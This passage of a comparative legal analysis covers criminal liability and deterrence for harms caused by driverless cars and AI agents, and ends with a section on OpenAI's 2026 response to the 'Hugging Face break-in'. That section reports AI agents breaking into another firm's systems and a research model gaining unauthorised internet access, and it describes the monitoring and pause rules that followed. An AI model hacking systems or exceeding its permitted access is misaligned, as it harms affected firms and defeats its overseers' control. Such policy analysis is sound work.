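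Citizens also forced the prosecution of three former executives of TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant when the tsunami of March 2011 caused meltdowns there. The charges concerned 44 deaths, mainly of sick and elderly people who had to leave the area, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. The men faced up to five years in prison. Black Belt News Network's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* reports that Tokyo courts acquitted them in 2019 and 2023. One defendant died before the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final in 2025. According to Newsday, the court ruled this way because it believed nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size.

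The TEPCO executives had received a warning that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, a height the company's own staff had calculated in 2008 from a government earthquake assessment. One executive asked for further study by outside engineers before the company built any defences. The criminal courts did not consider the forecast reliable enough to oblige the executives to shut down the reactors. In 2022 a civil court found former executives negligent, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2025.

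The leather-spray directors had also asked for more tests, but by then customers were in hospital. The TEPCO forecast concerned a tsunami that might not happen for centuries. An AI company's general estimate that a future model might cause a disaster is like the tsunami forecast, while a repeated failure in tests of its current product is closer to the hospital reports.

Foreseeability is only part of the problem in Japan. Even if no president of JR West knew enough to be guilty over Amagasaki, a prosecutor could have criticised how the company had assessed risks over many years. A British jury could consider such a failure in a corporate manslaughter trial, but Japanese courts could not punish the company for it. Relatives of the victims have campaigned for a law allowing courts to do so.

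### What South Korea requires of chief executives

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, gives top executives personal safety duties. A chief executive must set up a safety management system with enough staff and money, prevent accidents from recurring, carry out safety orders from the authorities, and check that the company complies with safety law. These duties concern how the executive runs the company, so the prosecutor need not show that the executive knew about the particular machine that killed someone.

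The Act applies to business owners and "responsible managing officers". The Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation defines such an officer as someone who represents the business and has general supervision of it, or someone with corresponding responsibility for safety. Appointing a safety officer does not exempt the chief executive, according to The Asia Business Daily, though a safety chief with real decision-making power can also be liable. Unlike French law, the Act therefore does not allow guilt to be transferred.

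If a breach of these duties leads to a worker's death, KLRI's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* allows a prison sentence of at least one year. An individual can instead be fined up to 1 billion won (roughly 600,000 euros), according to The In-House Lawyer. The company faces a separate fine of up to 5 billion won. The Act also covers deaths among the public caused by defects in products, public facilities and public transport, so it lacks the gap in Italian law that would let the company in the car case escape liability.

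Early sentences were mild. Chambers' *Recent Developments on Enforcement of Serious Accidents Punishment Act* reports that in the first judgment, in April 2023, a court gave the head of a construction company a suspended prison sentence over a fatal accident. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged the chairperson of a group of companies, who held no official post in any of them, because they believed the chairperson was really in control. HRD's *Negligence of Responsible Management Party led to industrial accident* describes another suspended sentence, for the head of an electronics manufacturer whose workers suffered toxic hepatitis from a chemical. But in September 2025 a trial court sentenced the head of the battery maker Aricell to 15 years in prison over a factory fire that killed 23 people.

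### Should executives go to prison?

The main argument for charging officers is that they cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. A large company can pay a fine out of revenue, and the manager whose conduct led to it may already have collected a bonus and left. Directors' insurance commonly pays for defence lawyers, which may leave an officer less worried about an investigation, but it does not remove the threat of prison.

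However, a company can arrange for someone less important to take the blame. When the criminologist John Braithwaite interviewed people at American drug companies for a 1984 book, he heard of a "vice-president responsible for going to jail", who would later be rewarded with a safer post. Rules based on formal titles make this easier to arrange. The Korean approach makes it harder, but a chief executive can also be a scapegoat if a court convicts them only because the public wants someone senior punished.

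Fear of prison may also lead officers to protect themselves in ways that do not reduce harm overall. They may ask staff not to put warnings in writing, or pay consultants for reports meant mainly to protect themselves. An officer may hold back a medical AI system even if it would save more patients than it harmed, because no prosecutor will charge anyone over the patients it would have saved. A rule like Park's at least reduces the incentive to stay ignorant, because an officer can be convicted without knowing of the violation.

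These objections are strongest against imprisoning someone for their position alone. They are weaker if the prosecutor has to prove that the officer neglected something they controlled, such as the safety budget or how warnings reached them. On that basis, the DeCosters' sentence is defensible, but imprisoning a careful chief executive whose team leader hid a warning would not be.

### The executive in the car case

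The table shows the likely result for the executive personally, apart from the company's liability.

| | Executive read the warning and postponed the fix | Warning stopped at a team leader |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably guilty of homicide under state law; the Park doctrine does not cover cars | Probably not guilty |
| United Kingdom | Probably guilty of manslaughter, or under section 37 | Guilty under section 37 if neglect let the warning get lost |
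| Germany | Guilty of negligent homicide at least | Guilty if poor organisation or supervision caused the death |
| France | Guilty; delegation is no defence | Probably not guilty |
| Japan | Probably guilty of professional negligence | Probably not guilty |
| South Korea | Guilty if responsible for the whole business or its safety | Guilty if that officer had not set up a proper safety system |

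In the first version, the executive took part in the decision, so a prosecutor hardly needs the rules on position. The leather-spray judgment makes the German case more serious. It rules out cost as an excuse for keeping a potentially deadly product in use, and 30 million euros would not threaten this company's existence. If the executive accepted that the cars would injure someone, a prosecutor could consider bodily injury resulting in death, which normally carries at least three years in prison. But the leather-spray directors had received dozens of reports of injuries, while this executive had only a warning about what the software missed.

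A Japanese defence lawyer would cite the TEPCO acquittals and argue that the executive was waiting for better evidence. That would be more convincing if the executive had ordered new tests and kept the cars off the road at night in the meantime, because those steps would suggest doubt about whether the repair was necessary rather than a wish to save money by postponing it.

In the second version, the executive's liability would depend mainly on whether they were responsible for how warnings were passed on. If their job included safety reporting and the company had no rule for passing on warnings about deaths, a British prosecutor could allege neglect, as in *Armour v Skeen*. As with corporate manslaughter, the executive would probably be acquitted if the team leader had deliberately evaded a sound system. A French executive who had validly delegated safety to a manager between them and the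 team leader would have a further defence. Delegating it to the team leader would not provide this defence, because the team leader could not order the fix.

If Congress extended the Park doctrine to driverless cars, the American result in the second version could change. The executive could no longer use ignorance as a defence, and could rely on the team leader's silence only if it had left the executive powerless. That would be hard to show if the executive could have set up a better way to receive warnings.

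## What each regime gives a developer reason to spend on safety

A company that cared only about money would pay for a safety fix if it cost less than the penalties the company could expect to avoid. Few companies reason so narrowly, but the calculation lets us compare fines from different countries. In the car case, most of the fines are too small to make the fix worth its cost.

### What the fix is worth to the company

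The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh what they stand to gain against the size of the penalty and the chance of suffering it. For a developer, let C be the cost of a fix, p0 the chance of harm without it and p1 the chance of harm with it. Let q be the chance that the authorities punish the company once harm has occurred, and S the penalty. The fix pays for itself if

(p0 − p1) × q × S > C

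In the car case, the fix costs 30 million euros (C). Using invented figures, suppose it cuts the chance of a fatal accident from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The company then has a financial reason to buy the fix only if q × S is more than 375 million euros, which is 30 million divided by 0.08.

The German bill would cap the fine for a negligent crime at 20 million euros, which is too low to justify the safety spending. Even if the fine were certain to follow a death, cutting the chance of paying it by 8 percentage points would be worth only 1.6 million. A fine of 5 per cent of turnover, here 1 billion euros, would be enough if the company expected to pay it after more than 37.5 per cent of fatal accidents. Germany's failed Corporate Sanctions Act would have allowed a fine of that size. Seiler (2026), in *Germany Raises Corporate Fine Caps And Formalises Corporate Assessment Criteria*, points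 out that three recent EU directives use the same benchmark, at least 5 per cent of turnover or 40 million euros, for the most serious offences. Those directives cover environmental crime, breaches of sanctions and corruption, but not negligent killing.

The formula assumes that the company pays for an accident even if it had installed the fix, as under strict liability. If courts instead acquit companies that installed the fix, installing it removes the whole 10 per cent risk of punishment, and q × S needs to exceed only 300 million. A rule that acquits careful companies therefore gives companies slightly more reason to be careful.

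The executive in the car case, however, postponed the fix rather than refusing it. A six-month delay saves the company only about 750,000 euros in interest. If the 10 and 2 per cent figures describe the risk during those six months, q × S needs to exceed only about 9.4 million euros for prompt repair to pay.

| Maximum fine | Amount for this company | Chance of punishment needed to make it buy the fix | Chance needed to make it buy the fix six months sooner |
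|---|---|---|---|
| France, death during automated driving | €375,000 | Never enough | Never enough |
| Arizona, any felony | $1 million | Never enough | Never enough |
| Germany, negligent crime, current law | €5 million | Never enough | Never enough |
| Germany, negligent crime, 2026 bill | €20 million | Never enough | 47% |
| UK, corporate manslaughter, top of the guideline range | £20 million (about €23 million) | Never enough | 41% |
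| EU AI Act, most duties (3% of turnover) | €600 million | 62.5% | 1.6% |
| 5% of turnover | €1 billion | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses (7% of turnover) | €1.4 billion | 27% | 0.7% |

The difference between the last two columns also bears on guilt. Buying the fix costs 375 million euros for each death it prevents, while the US Department of Transportation values each prevented death at roughly 13 million dollars when it decides whether a safety measure is worth buying. A company could reasonably argue from those numbers for never buying the fix, at least if it kept the cars off the road at night. Buying it six months sooner costs 9.4 million euros for each death prevented, which is within the usual range, so the delay is much harder to defend.

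British judges can go above the guideline range for a company this large, but a fine of 375 million euros would be about 16 times the top figure. American federal prosecutors have obtained sums on that scale, such as the 900 million dollars General Motors paid over its ignition switches. That penalty was for concealing a defect, but it still gives carmakers some reason to make repairs, because a manufacturer that reports a safety defect must also recall the cars and fix them.

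The calculation gives much worse results for rare disasters, so fines imposed after the event are a poor way to make companies guard against them. If the fix cut the risk from one in a thousand to one in five thousand, q × S would have to exceed 37.5 billion euros, nearly twice the company's annual turnover. A start-up with 50 million euros in the bank cannot pay a larger fine, whatever the statute allows.

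### The EU AI Act and fines without an accident

The AI Act's fines are administrative and do not require a crime. Regulators have been able to impose them for prohibited uses, such as social scoring, since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for intentional or negligent breaches of their duties, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

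These fines would not apply to the driverless car, because the Act leaves cars largely to vehicle-approval law. Under that law the Commission can fine a manufacturer up to 30,000 euros for each vehicle that breaks the rules, so the maximum for a fleet of 12,500 cars would be 375 million euros.

In the agent case, the 3 per cent fine could apply if the agents ran on a powerful general-purpose model that the company already offered in the EU. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a company whose unreleased agents broke into another firm might escape this fine too.

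A regulator can fine a company for a breach even if nobody has died. The company therefore compares the cost of fixing a defect with the fine multiplied by the chance that an inspection will find the defect. If the maximum fine is 600 million euros, a chance above 5 per cent justifies spending 30 million on the fix. If the chance of punishment is the same, a fine that depends on a death has to be twelve and a half times as large to have this effect. British health and safety law achieves something similar within criminal law.

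### Profits, damages and prison

German authorities can take the profit from an offence as well as punish the company with a fine. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2015), the German parliament's research service, explain that the total fine should exceed the offender's benefit. In the Volkswagen case it did so by only half a per cent. A company that expected to gain 995 million euros and to pay back a billion if caught would obey the law only if it thought the chance of getting caught was above 99.5 per cent. With the bill's 20 million euro cap, the threshold would still be 98 per cent. Seiler expects the higher caps to matter more in small and medium-sized cases, where the punitive part is a larger share of the total. The car case is one of these in terms of profit, although the company is enormous.

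Damages can matter more than any fine, particularly in the United States. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about 243 million dollars over a crash in which a driver using Autopilot killed a young woman. If the company in the car case expected to pay similar damages and lose another 200 million euros of business because customers or regulators no longer trusted its cars, it would have reason to buy the fix even without criminal law. A German company that expected the same loss of business would not, because German courts typically award a bereaved relative around 10,000 euros for the bereavement itself, plus any lost financial support. Criminal fines are therefore more important as a reason to spend on safety in Germany, but the current cap keeps them too low to provide that reason.

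In *Politics and Corporate Crime Legislation*, Khanna doubts that corporate criminal liability adds much deterrence to what civil liability already provides. That doubt is more plausible for a fine than for a permit suspension like the one that took Cruise's cars off the road.

A threat of prison puts managers' own interests at stake. *Criminally Bad Management* (Buell 2017) describes managers as prime targets for such incentives because of their influence over employees, even when they commit no crime themselves. An executive might earn a bonus of 500,000 euros by postponing a safety fix to stay within budget. If postponing the fix adds 8 percentage points to the chance of a death, and the executive has a 50% chance of being convicted if someone dies, the delay adds 4 points to their chance of going to prison. The threat outweighs the bonus if the executive considers prison worse than losing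 12.5 million euros. Many people would, but an executive who expects to have changed jobs before anyone dies may think conviction much less likely.

### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody at a real company knows the chance of a death to within a few percentage points, and the people who estimate it may want the estimate to be low. The engineer who finds the defect, the manager who controls the budget and the shareholders who pay the fine also have different interests.

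*Battle for our Souls* (Arlen and Kornhauser, 2022) draws on psychology to correct other parts of the model. People care about others, the law can influence them by expressing condemnation, and they make most decisions by intuition. An engineer may report a defect simply because she does not want anyone to die, and a team that treats such reports as disloyal may teach her to stop making them. Airbus and Air France have spent years contesting charges that carried a fine of only 225,000 euros each. The effect on their reputations and other legal claims probably explains much of this, but it is hard to believe that their executives are indifferent to a conviction for killing 228 people.

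Companies can also influence q. ProMarket, summarising the same research, notes that many American states and other countries limit corporate liability to the acts of the board or senior management, which can weaken deterrence. Under such a rule, a company is less likely to be convicted if a warning stops at a team leader. Spending money to get the warning to an executive makes the cars safer, but it also creates evidence against the company if the executive then does nothing.

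### Why a company might not look for its own offences

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) identified a general form of this problem. A company can deter crime by monitoring its employees. But monitoring also produces evidence of the crimes that still occur, and under strict liability the company pays for each one the authorities discover. If that evidence costs the company more than deterrence saves it, the company has a reason to monitor less.

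Suppose a trading firm's staff commit ten frauds a year, and the authorities discover one and fine the firm 50 million euros. If the firm hired investigators, its staff would commit only six frauds, but the investigators' files would help the authorities discover three, and the fines would total 150 million. The firm would have prevented four frauds, but it would pay 100 million euros more a year in fines, plus the cost of the investigators. Doubling the fine for each fraud would raise that increase in fines to 200 million.

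Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, compare strict liability with rules that reduce or remove a company's liability if it tries to prevent and report wrongdoing. They favor combining the two, with a high penalty for companies that do nothing and a much lower one for those that monitor their staff, report what they find and cooperate. In the example, the fine might fall to 10 million for each fraud the firm's own investigators uncover and report. Three frauds would then cost the firm 30 million, and it would hire the investigators if they cost less than 20 million.

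Arlen and Kraakman would normally keep some of the penalty. A company that never paid for its employees' offences would have little reason to avoid kinds of business in which such offences are common. The remaining penalty preserves that reason, and the discount rewards the company for looking for offences. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, calls such mixtures composite regimes.

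### Warnings as evidence

Arlen's argument concerned crimes by employees, but it applies even more directly to dangerous software. A company may not know whether its cars detect people at night until someone tests them. The test carries little legal risk if the company will repair any defect it reveals. If the company probably won't, a report of the defect may raise the chance of punishment after a death from, say, 10 per cent to 60 per cent. If the chance of a death is 10 per cent and the fine is 1 billion euros, the report adds 50 million euros to the company's expected penalties. Under the current German maximum of 5 million euros, it adds 250,000. Larger fines therefore give companies more reason to repair known defects, but also more reason not to look for unknown ones.

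Developers have to test to make products that work, so the more likely distortion is in what they write down and whom they tell. In 2008 General Motors gave employees a presentation advising them to avoid words such as "deathtrap" in documents about safety, and to write that a part "does not perform to design" instead of calling it a defect. Its engineers may have kept finding faults, but a manager skimming a report written this way would find it harder to see which faults might kill someone. An AI company could do the same by calling a break-in "unexpected tool use" or asking staff to report incidents only by telephone.

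Even an honest developer has some reason to be cautious. Testing a driverless car can produce thousands of failures, most of them harmless, and engineers have to decide which to fix first. If one of those failures later causes a death, a prosecutor will find the report that described it. The engineers may have had good reasons to rank that failure low, but a jury will read the report knowing that the failure led to a death.

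Hacking offences that require knowledge give developers the most reason to stay ignorant, because a careful record of the first break-in can leave a tester worse off than no record. Negligence offences give them less reason, at least where failing to test can itself count as negligence. A duty to keep logs also weakens this incentive, because a missing log then becomes evidence against the company.

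Lawmakers can also keep a company's internal safety findings out of court. Arlen and Kraakman note that some American states do this for environmental audit reports. If the same privilege covered AI safety tests, engineers could write more freely. But in the car case it would also remove the best evidence against an executive who read a warning and did nothing. Many of the environmental laws withdraw the privilege if the company does not promptly correct the problem, and a privilege for AI would need the same condition.

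### Credit for compliance programmes

Reducing liability for careful companies works only if courts and prosecutors can recognise them. Krawiec, in *Organizational Misconduct*, argues that American law has been moving towards this approach since the sentencing guidelines of 1991, and that courts and agencies usually judge a company's care by whether it had internal compliance structures. These structures are easy to imitate, because a company can buy a training course and a reporting hotline for far less than it costs to delay a launch, and to outsiders both may seem to show the same commitment to safety.

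The value of the credit depends on the penalty it reduces. In the car case, a good compliance programme that halved a 20 million euro German fine would save the company 10 million euros after a death. If the chance of a death were 10 per cent, and the chance of punishment after one were 50 per cent, the expected saving would be half a million euros. That would pay for training and some documents, but hardly for a team able to stop a release. Seiler adds that the German bill sets no fixed discount, so a company cannot easily calculate what cooperation would save it. American prosecutors, by contrast, publish the reductions they offer.

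The credit gives a developer more reason to spend on safety where it can prevent liability. Pohlmann & Company emphasise that under section 130 of the German Act, a manager who took the necessary supervisory measures has breached no duty, so the company is not liable on that ground. Italy's defence of an adequate model and the British defence of adequate or reasonable procedures have the same effect, although neither applies when a pedestrian dies. Section 250 of the British Crime and Policing Act provides no such defence.

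Pohlmann & Company suggest testing a programme by asking whether its controls still work when they are inconvenient and whether reports lead to visible consequences. An AI company could answer by showing how long it took to act on each recorded incident and whether its safety staff had ever stopped a test that the product team wanted to continue. These are better signs than a policy document because they require the company to give something up.

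The quality of the investigation after an accident matters too. Albrecht vom Kolke and colleagues describe a German case in which senior management hired a law firm for an investigation that turned out to be a "fig leaf". The board commissioned a second investigation, which reached fundamentally different conclusions, and prosecutors counted the first against the company. Vom Kolke and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to earn a particularly large reduction under the bill. But German law does not clearly settle whether employees may refuse to incriminate themselves when their employer questions them. An engineer who fears prosecution may therefore say little, even if the company wants to learn what went wrong.

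### The danger of deterring too much

Criminal liability may also keep useful products off the market. A developer can be punished for the deaths its system causes but earns nothing from most of the deaths it prevents. If a fleet of driverless cars prevented twenty deaths a year and caused five that no reasonable care could avoid, a heavy penalty for each of the five might persuade the company to withdraw the cars, and fifteen more people would die each year.

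Weigend replies that this is a reason to require negligence, not to rule out punishment, and that answer deals with most of the problem. But developers do not always know what care a court will consider reasonable. A company that fears misjudging the standard may spend on precautions that achieve little, or leave out a useful function because nobody can say how much testing it requires. Rettenmaier objects, among other things, that the German bill extends punishment for negligence beyond what the EU directive requires. Prison makes the uncertainty worse, because a manager cannot spread that risk across many products as a company can.

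Companies can respond by moving, but this gives them limited protection. A firm that runs driverless cars in Munich is subject to German law for deaths there, even if its engineers work in California. Research is easier to move. A developer might run its agent tests in a country with weaker rules, although the country where the victim's servers are located may still claim jurisdiction. Companies probably delay products in strict countries more often than they leave. Apple, for example, delayed its AI features for iPhone users in the EU by several months, citing EU digital competition rules.

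The law is meant to deter some activity. A company that won't run its cars at night because they fail to detect pedestrians has responded as it should. Deterrence does harm when a penalty depends on bad luck or unclear rules, because more care then does little to reduce the risk of being punished. Clear duties, checked before release, would reduce that harm and give companies more reason to pay for safety fixes than most of the fines available after a death.

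| Regime | Conduct it rewards | Conduct it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal law | Reporting defects and offences early, cooperating with prosecutors | Misleading regulators, but also writing candid warnings |
| American states that require a senior manager's fault | Careful decisions by senior managers who know of a danger | Sending warnings to senior managers |
| United Kingdom | Giving warnings a reliable route upwards, taking practicable precautions before an accident | Leaving dangerous decisions to a badly supervised hierarchy |
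| Germany | Supervision that works in practice, honest investigation afterwards | Profitable offences if detection is nearly certain, cheap neglect hardly at all |
| Italy | An independent monitor, safety at work | Saving money at workers' expense, but not at pedestrians' |
| France | Delegating safety to people with real power and a budget | Negligence by senior managers, but also telling them about an intrusion in progress |
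| Netherlands | Reasonable care throughout the company | Tolerating repeated mistakes, though the fines are low |
| South Korea | Chief executives who fund and check a safety system | Appointing a safety officer without power |
| EU AI Act | Assessing risks and reporting incidents once the duties apply | Neglecting those duties, even if nobody is hurt |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, if passed | Reasonable safeguards against hacking by agents | Staying ignorant of what agents can do, and perhaps releasing models whose safeguards users can remove |

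## Evidence on whether criminal liability makes companies safer

Prosecutors have charged so few AI developers that researchers have very little data on how criminal liability affects spending on AI safety. The evidence comes from building sites, factories, mines and banks. Much of it is weak, because the companies prosecutors charge differ from those they don't, and because work had often been getting safer for years before legislators toughened the law.

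### Deaths at work in South Korea

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act has exposed chief executives to prison since January 2022. For two years it covered only enterprises with at least 50 employees and construction projects worth more than 5 billion won, which created conditions close to an experiment. Park, Woo and Lee compared the change in accident rates at covered enterprises with the change at those not yet covered. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general improvement in safety equipment.

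A study using nationwide statistics for 2017 to 2023 found no statistically significant reduction in injuries or deaths, but disease rates fell significantly in construction. The Act seems an unlikely cause of that fall, because many occupational diseases take years to develop.

The study may have missed a real effect. Smaller employers knew that the Act would reach most of them in January 2024, and any that prepared early would have made the two groups look alike. Executives had also seen little punishment by then. The first judgment came in April 2023, and BizHankook's *Will the Supreme Court Establish Sentencing Guidelines* reports that the justice minister, Jung Sung-ho, later complained that courts were suspending too many sentences under the Act. The head of Aricell was sentenced to 15 years in 2025, so only later data can show whether that sentence deterred anyone.

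The raw death counts look better for the Act, but they are weaker evidence. In the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, Kim (2024) reported that deaths in industrial accidents fell by 7.1 per cent in 2023, and that the government would not credit the Act. That caution was reasonable, because deaths fell by 12, to 244, at the larger workplaces the Act covered, and by 34, to 354, at the smaller ones it did not. Chance alone often moves a yearly total of about 250 deaths by 15 or so.

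Workplace deaths in South Korea were already falling before the Act. Kang (2022), in *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*, gives a rate of 15.56 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2000 and 4.31 in 2021, an average fall of about 6 per cent a year. Deaths in construction fell from 341 in 2022 to 276 in 2024, according to the news site BizHankook, but the industry was in recession, and fewer people working on building sites means fewer deaths.

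Companies may have spent some of their effort on paperwork to protect their executives. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* quotes a complaint that everyone on site was preparing such documents once the Act took effect. A few quotations do not show how common this was, but companies would have a reason to do it if executives can defend themselves by proving that a safety system existed. Park and Hahn (2024), in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, use a game-theoretic model and find that heavier liability for executives does not guarantee fewer accidents. The result depends partly on how much control executives have over workers. An AI company's executives can switch a model off, but they may have little control over what it does while it is running.

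### Convictions in Britain and compliance models in Italy

When the British government proposed the offence of corporate manslaughter, it expected 10 to 13 prosecutions a year. Courts convicted only about 25 companies in the first decade, and the earliest fines were a few hundred thousand pounds each. A large company could reasonably have ignored a risk that small. The 2016 sentencing guideline raised the fines but did not make large companies easier to convict.

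Deaths at work in Great Britain fell sharply around the time the Act came into force in April 2008, from more than 220 in the previous year to about 150 two years later. But the financial crisis cut construction work in the same period, and there had been no convictions under the Act yet. Inspectors were also securing hundreds of convictions a year under ordinary health and safety law. Nobody could separate the effect of one rarely used offence from these other factors, so the British record provides little evidence on whether the threat of a manslaughter conviction changes the behaviour of a company that has reason to fear one.

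Italian compliance models are hard to evaluate for a different reason. Companies choose whether to adopt one, and careful companies are more likely to do so, so adopters would probably have fewer accidents even if the models did nothing. In 2008 Italy required its courts to presume that a model was suitable if it followed certain standards, including the safety-management standard OHSAS 18001. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) matched certification records for that standard with American injury data. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek a certificate, but also that injuries and illnesses fell by about a fifth after certification.

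The study's result is moderately encouraging for Italy's approach. But outside auditors check a certified workplace, whereas a company can write its own Decree 231 model and appoint the people who monitor it. The study also measured the effects of the safety system, not whether the threat of prosecution led companies to adopt it.

### Reviews of corporate deterrence

The broadest evidence comes from two reviews by the same team of criminologists. The later one, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. The measures studied were laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (such as inspections) and mixtures of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and it did so only in some types of study. Mixtures had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey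 and colleagues suggest that combining regular inspections with cooperation or education could have a substantial effect.

The earlier and longer review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), is less hopeful. It found that punitive sanctions tended to deter, but few of the effects were statistically significant. New laws had a modest effect on companies, which appeared only in studies that compared companies at a single point in time. Regulatory policy worked consistently on individuals, but the results for companies were contradictory and not statistically significant. A few measures seemed to make offending worse.

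In an evidence map, 3ie, an organisation that promotes impact evaluation, gives the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues a low confidence rating and the one by Simpson and colleagues a high rating. The more cautious findings of Simpson and colleagues therefore deserve more weight where the two reviews differ.

Both reviews share the faults of the studies they combine. Some asked managers or students what they would do in an imaginary situation, and respondents who say they would not fix prices don't risk losing a bonus. Simpson and colleagues found larger effects in studies without experimental designs or statistical controls, which suggests that some of the apparent deterrence came from poor methods. Braithwaite's (2016) commentary on the later review, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praises the review's diligence but notes that the underlying studies were limited for most of its tests.

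Prosecutions of companies are rare and varied, so a study can easily miss a useful effect, and a lack of significant effects does not show that punishment fails. Still, the reviews weaken any confident claim that a new corporate offence would by itself make AI safer, and they give some support to checking companies before an accident.

### Settlements and repeat offenders

If deferred prosecution agreements reformed companies, few companies that signed them should face prosecutors again. In 2021 the US Justice Department reported that between 10 and 20 per cent of its significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. An agreement can also fail because the company breaks it, as Boeing did with its 2021 agreement.

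In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Lund and Sarin (2021) found that repeat offending by public companies was rising. Repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their revenue and market value. Lund and Sarin doubt that fines alone can deter such companies.

Company size also makes repeat offending hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company with 10,000 employees has a 2 per cent chance each year of committing an offence that prosecutors discover. An equally honest company with 300,000 employees would then have a 45 per cent chance. Prosecutors also choose which companies to settle with, so a comparison between those companies and convicted ones would partly measure the prosecutors' choices. The repeat-offending figures show that settlements often fail to prevent another offence, but not that trials would have prevented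 more.

### Publicity and inspections

Some of the best evidence of deterrence comes from publicity about violations. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, began issuing press releases about serious violators, normally only when the penalty exceeded about $40,000. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compares what happened near factories with penalties just below and just above that cutoff. The two groups were much alike, but only factories above the cutoff were likely to appear in the local newspaper, so any later difference nearby probably came from the publicity.

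A press release led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to keep their workers from demanding higher pay or leaving. In an article about the study, the American Economic Association warns that weaker unions and the decline of local news could reduce the effect.

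Publicity also made mines safer. A 2010 American law required mine owners that report to the stock-market regulator to include safety violations in their financial reports, although the violations were already public. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not have to report. Injuries fell by 13 per cent and citations for violations by 11 per cent, although the owners' legal liability for an accident had not changed.

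The study with the strongest design tested inspections. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied 409 Californian workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection, and compared each with a similar workplace that was eligible but not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces.

None of these measures was a criminal penalty. A trial also produces publicity, and a conviction may damage a company more than a press release about a regulatory fine, but it comes years later. The families of those who died on Flight 447 waited almost 17 years for a conviction. If most of the deterrent effect comes from publicity, a regulator that publishes its findings within months may deter companies more than a prosecutor does.

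### Whom people blame when a human and a machine both err

Deterrence also depends on whom jurors blame, because a manufacturer has less to fear if they blame the human driver. In an early set of experiments, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) had people read about fatal crashes of cars controlled jointly by a human and a computer. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human.

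Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked whether people make allowance for the difficulty of taking over from a failing system. Participants recognised that automation had made drivers less able to avoid the crash, but still mainly blamed them. This supports Elish's account of the moral crumple zone and suggests that Vasquez would have been unwise to rely on a jury's sympathy for bored safety drivers.

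Newer work suggests that people judge a carmaker more harshly when its car drives itself. De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked participants about accidents that were someone else's fault. Participants still held the maker of a self-driving car more liable than a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car, because they more readily imagined how the self-driving car might have avoided the accident.

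These results are compatible because people blame the human who should have been watching, and blame the company when there was no such human. The Miami jury that found against Tesla over an Autopilot crash still assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver. In the car case, nobody was at the wheel, so jurors would probably blame the company and the executive who had read the warning.

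Participants in such experiments usually read a short description and mark a scale, whereas jurors hear evidence for days, discuss it, and must follow instructions about reasonable doubt. Criminal juries also cannot divide responsibility into percentages, as civil juries can. This makes the experiments a better guide to jurors' initial sympathies than to their verdicts. The experiments matter less in Germany and the Netherlands, where professional judges must give written reasons for a conviction.

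### What OpenAI changed in 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI made changes that look like a response to a legal threat. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after that, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

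OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the break-in as one of two main reasons. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that this policy required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

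Before the changes, OpenAI monitored only the work it considered most dangerous. It now requires monitoring whenever models above a certain capability use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Staff are expected to pause the work if the system raises its highest alert and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the models it covers.

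In late September the company turned to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, but calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". The August safeguards had already proved incomplete. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Advanced training now runs without live internet access.

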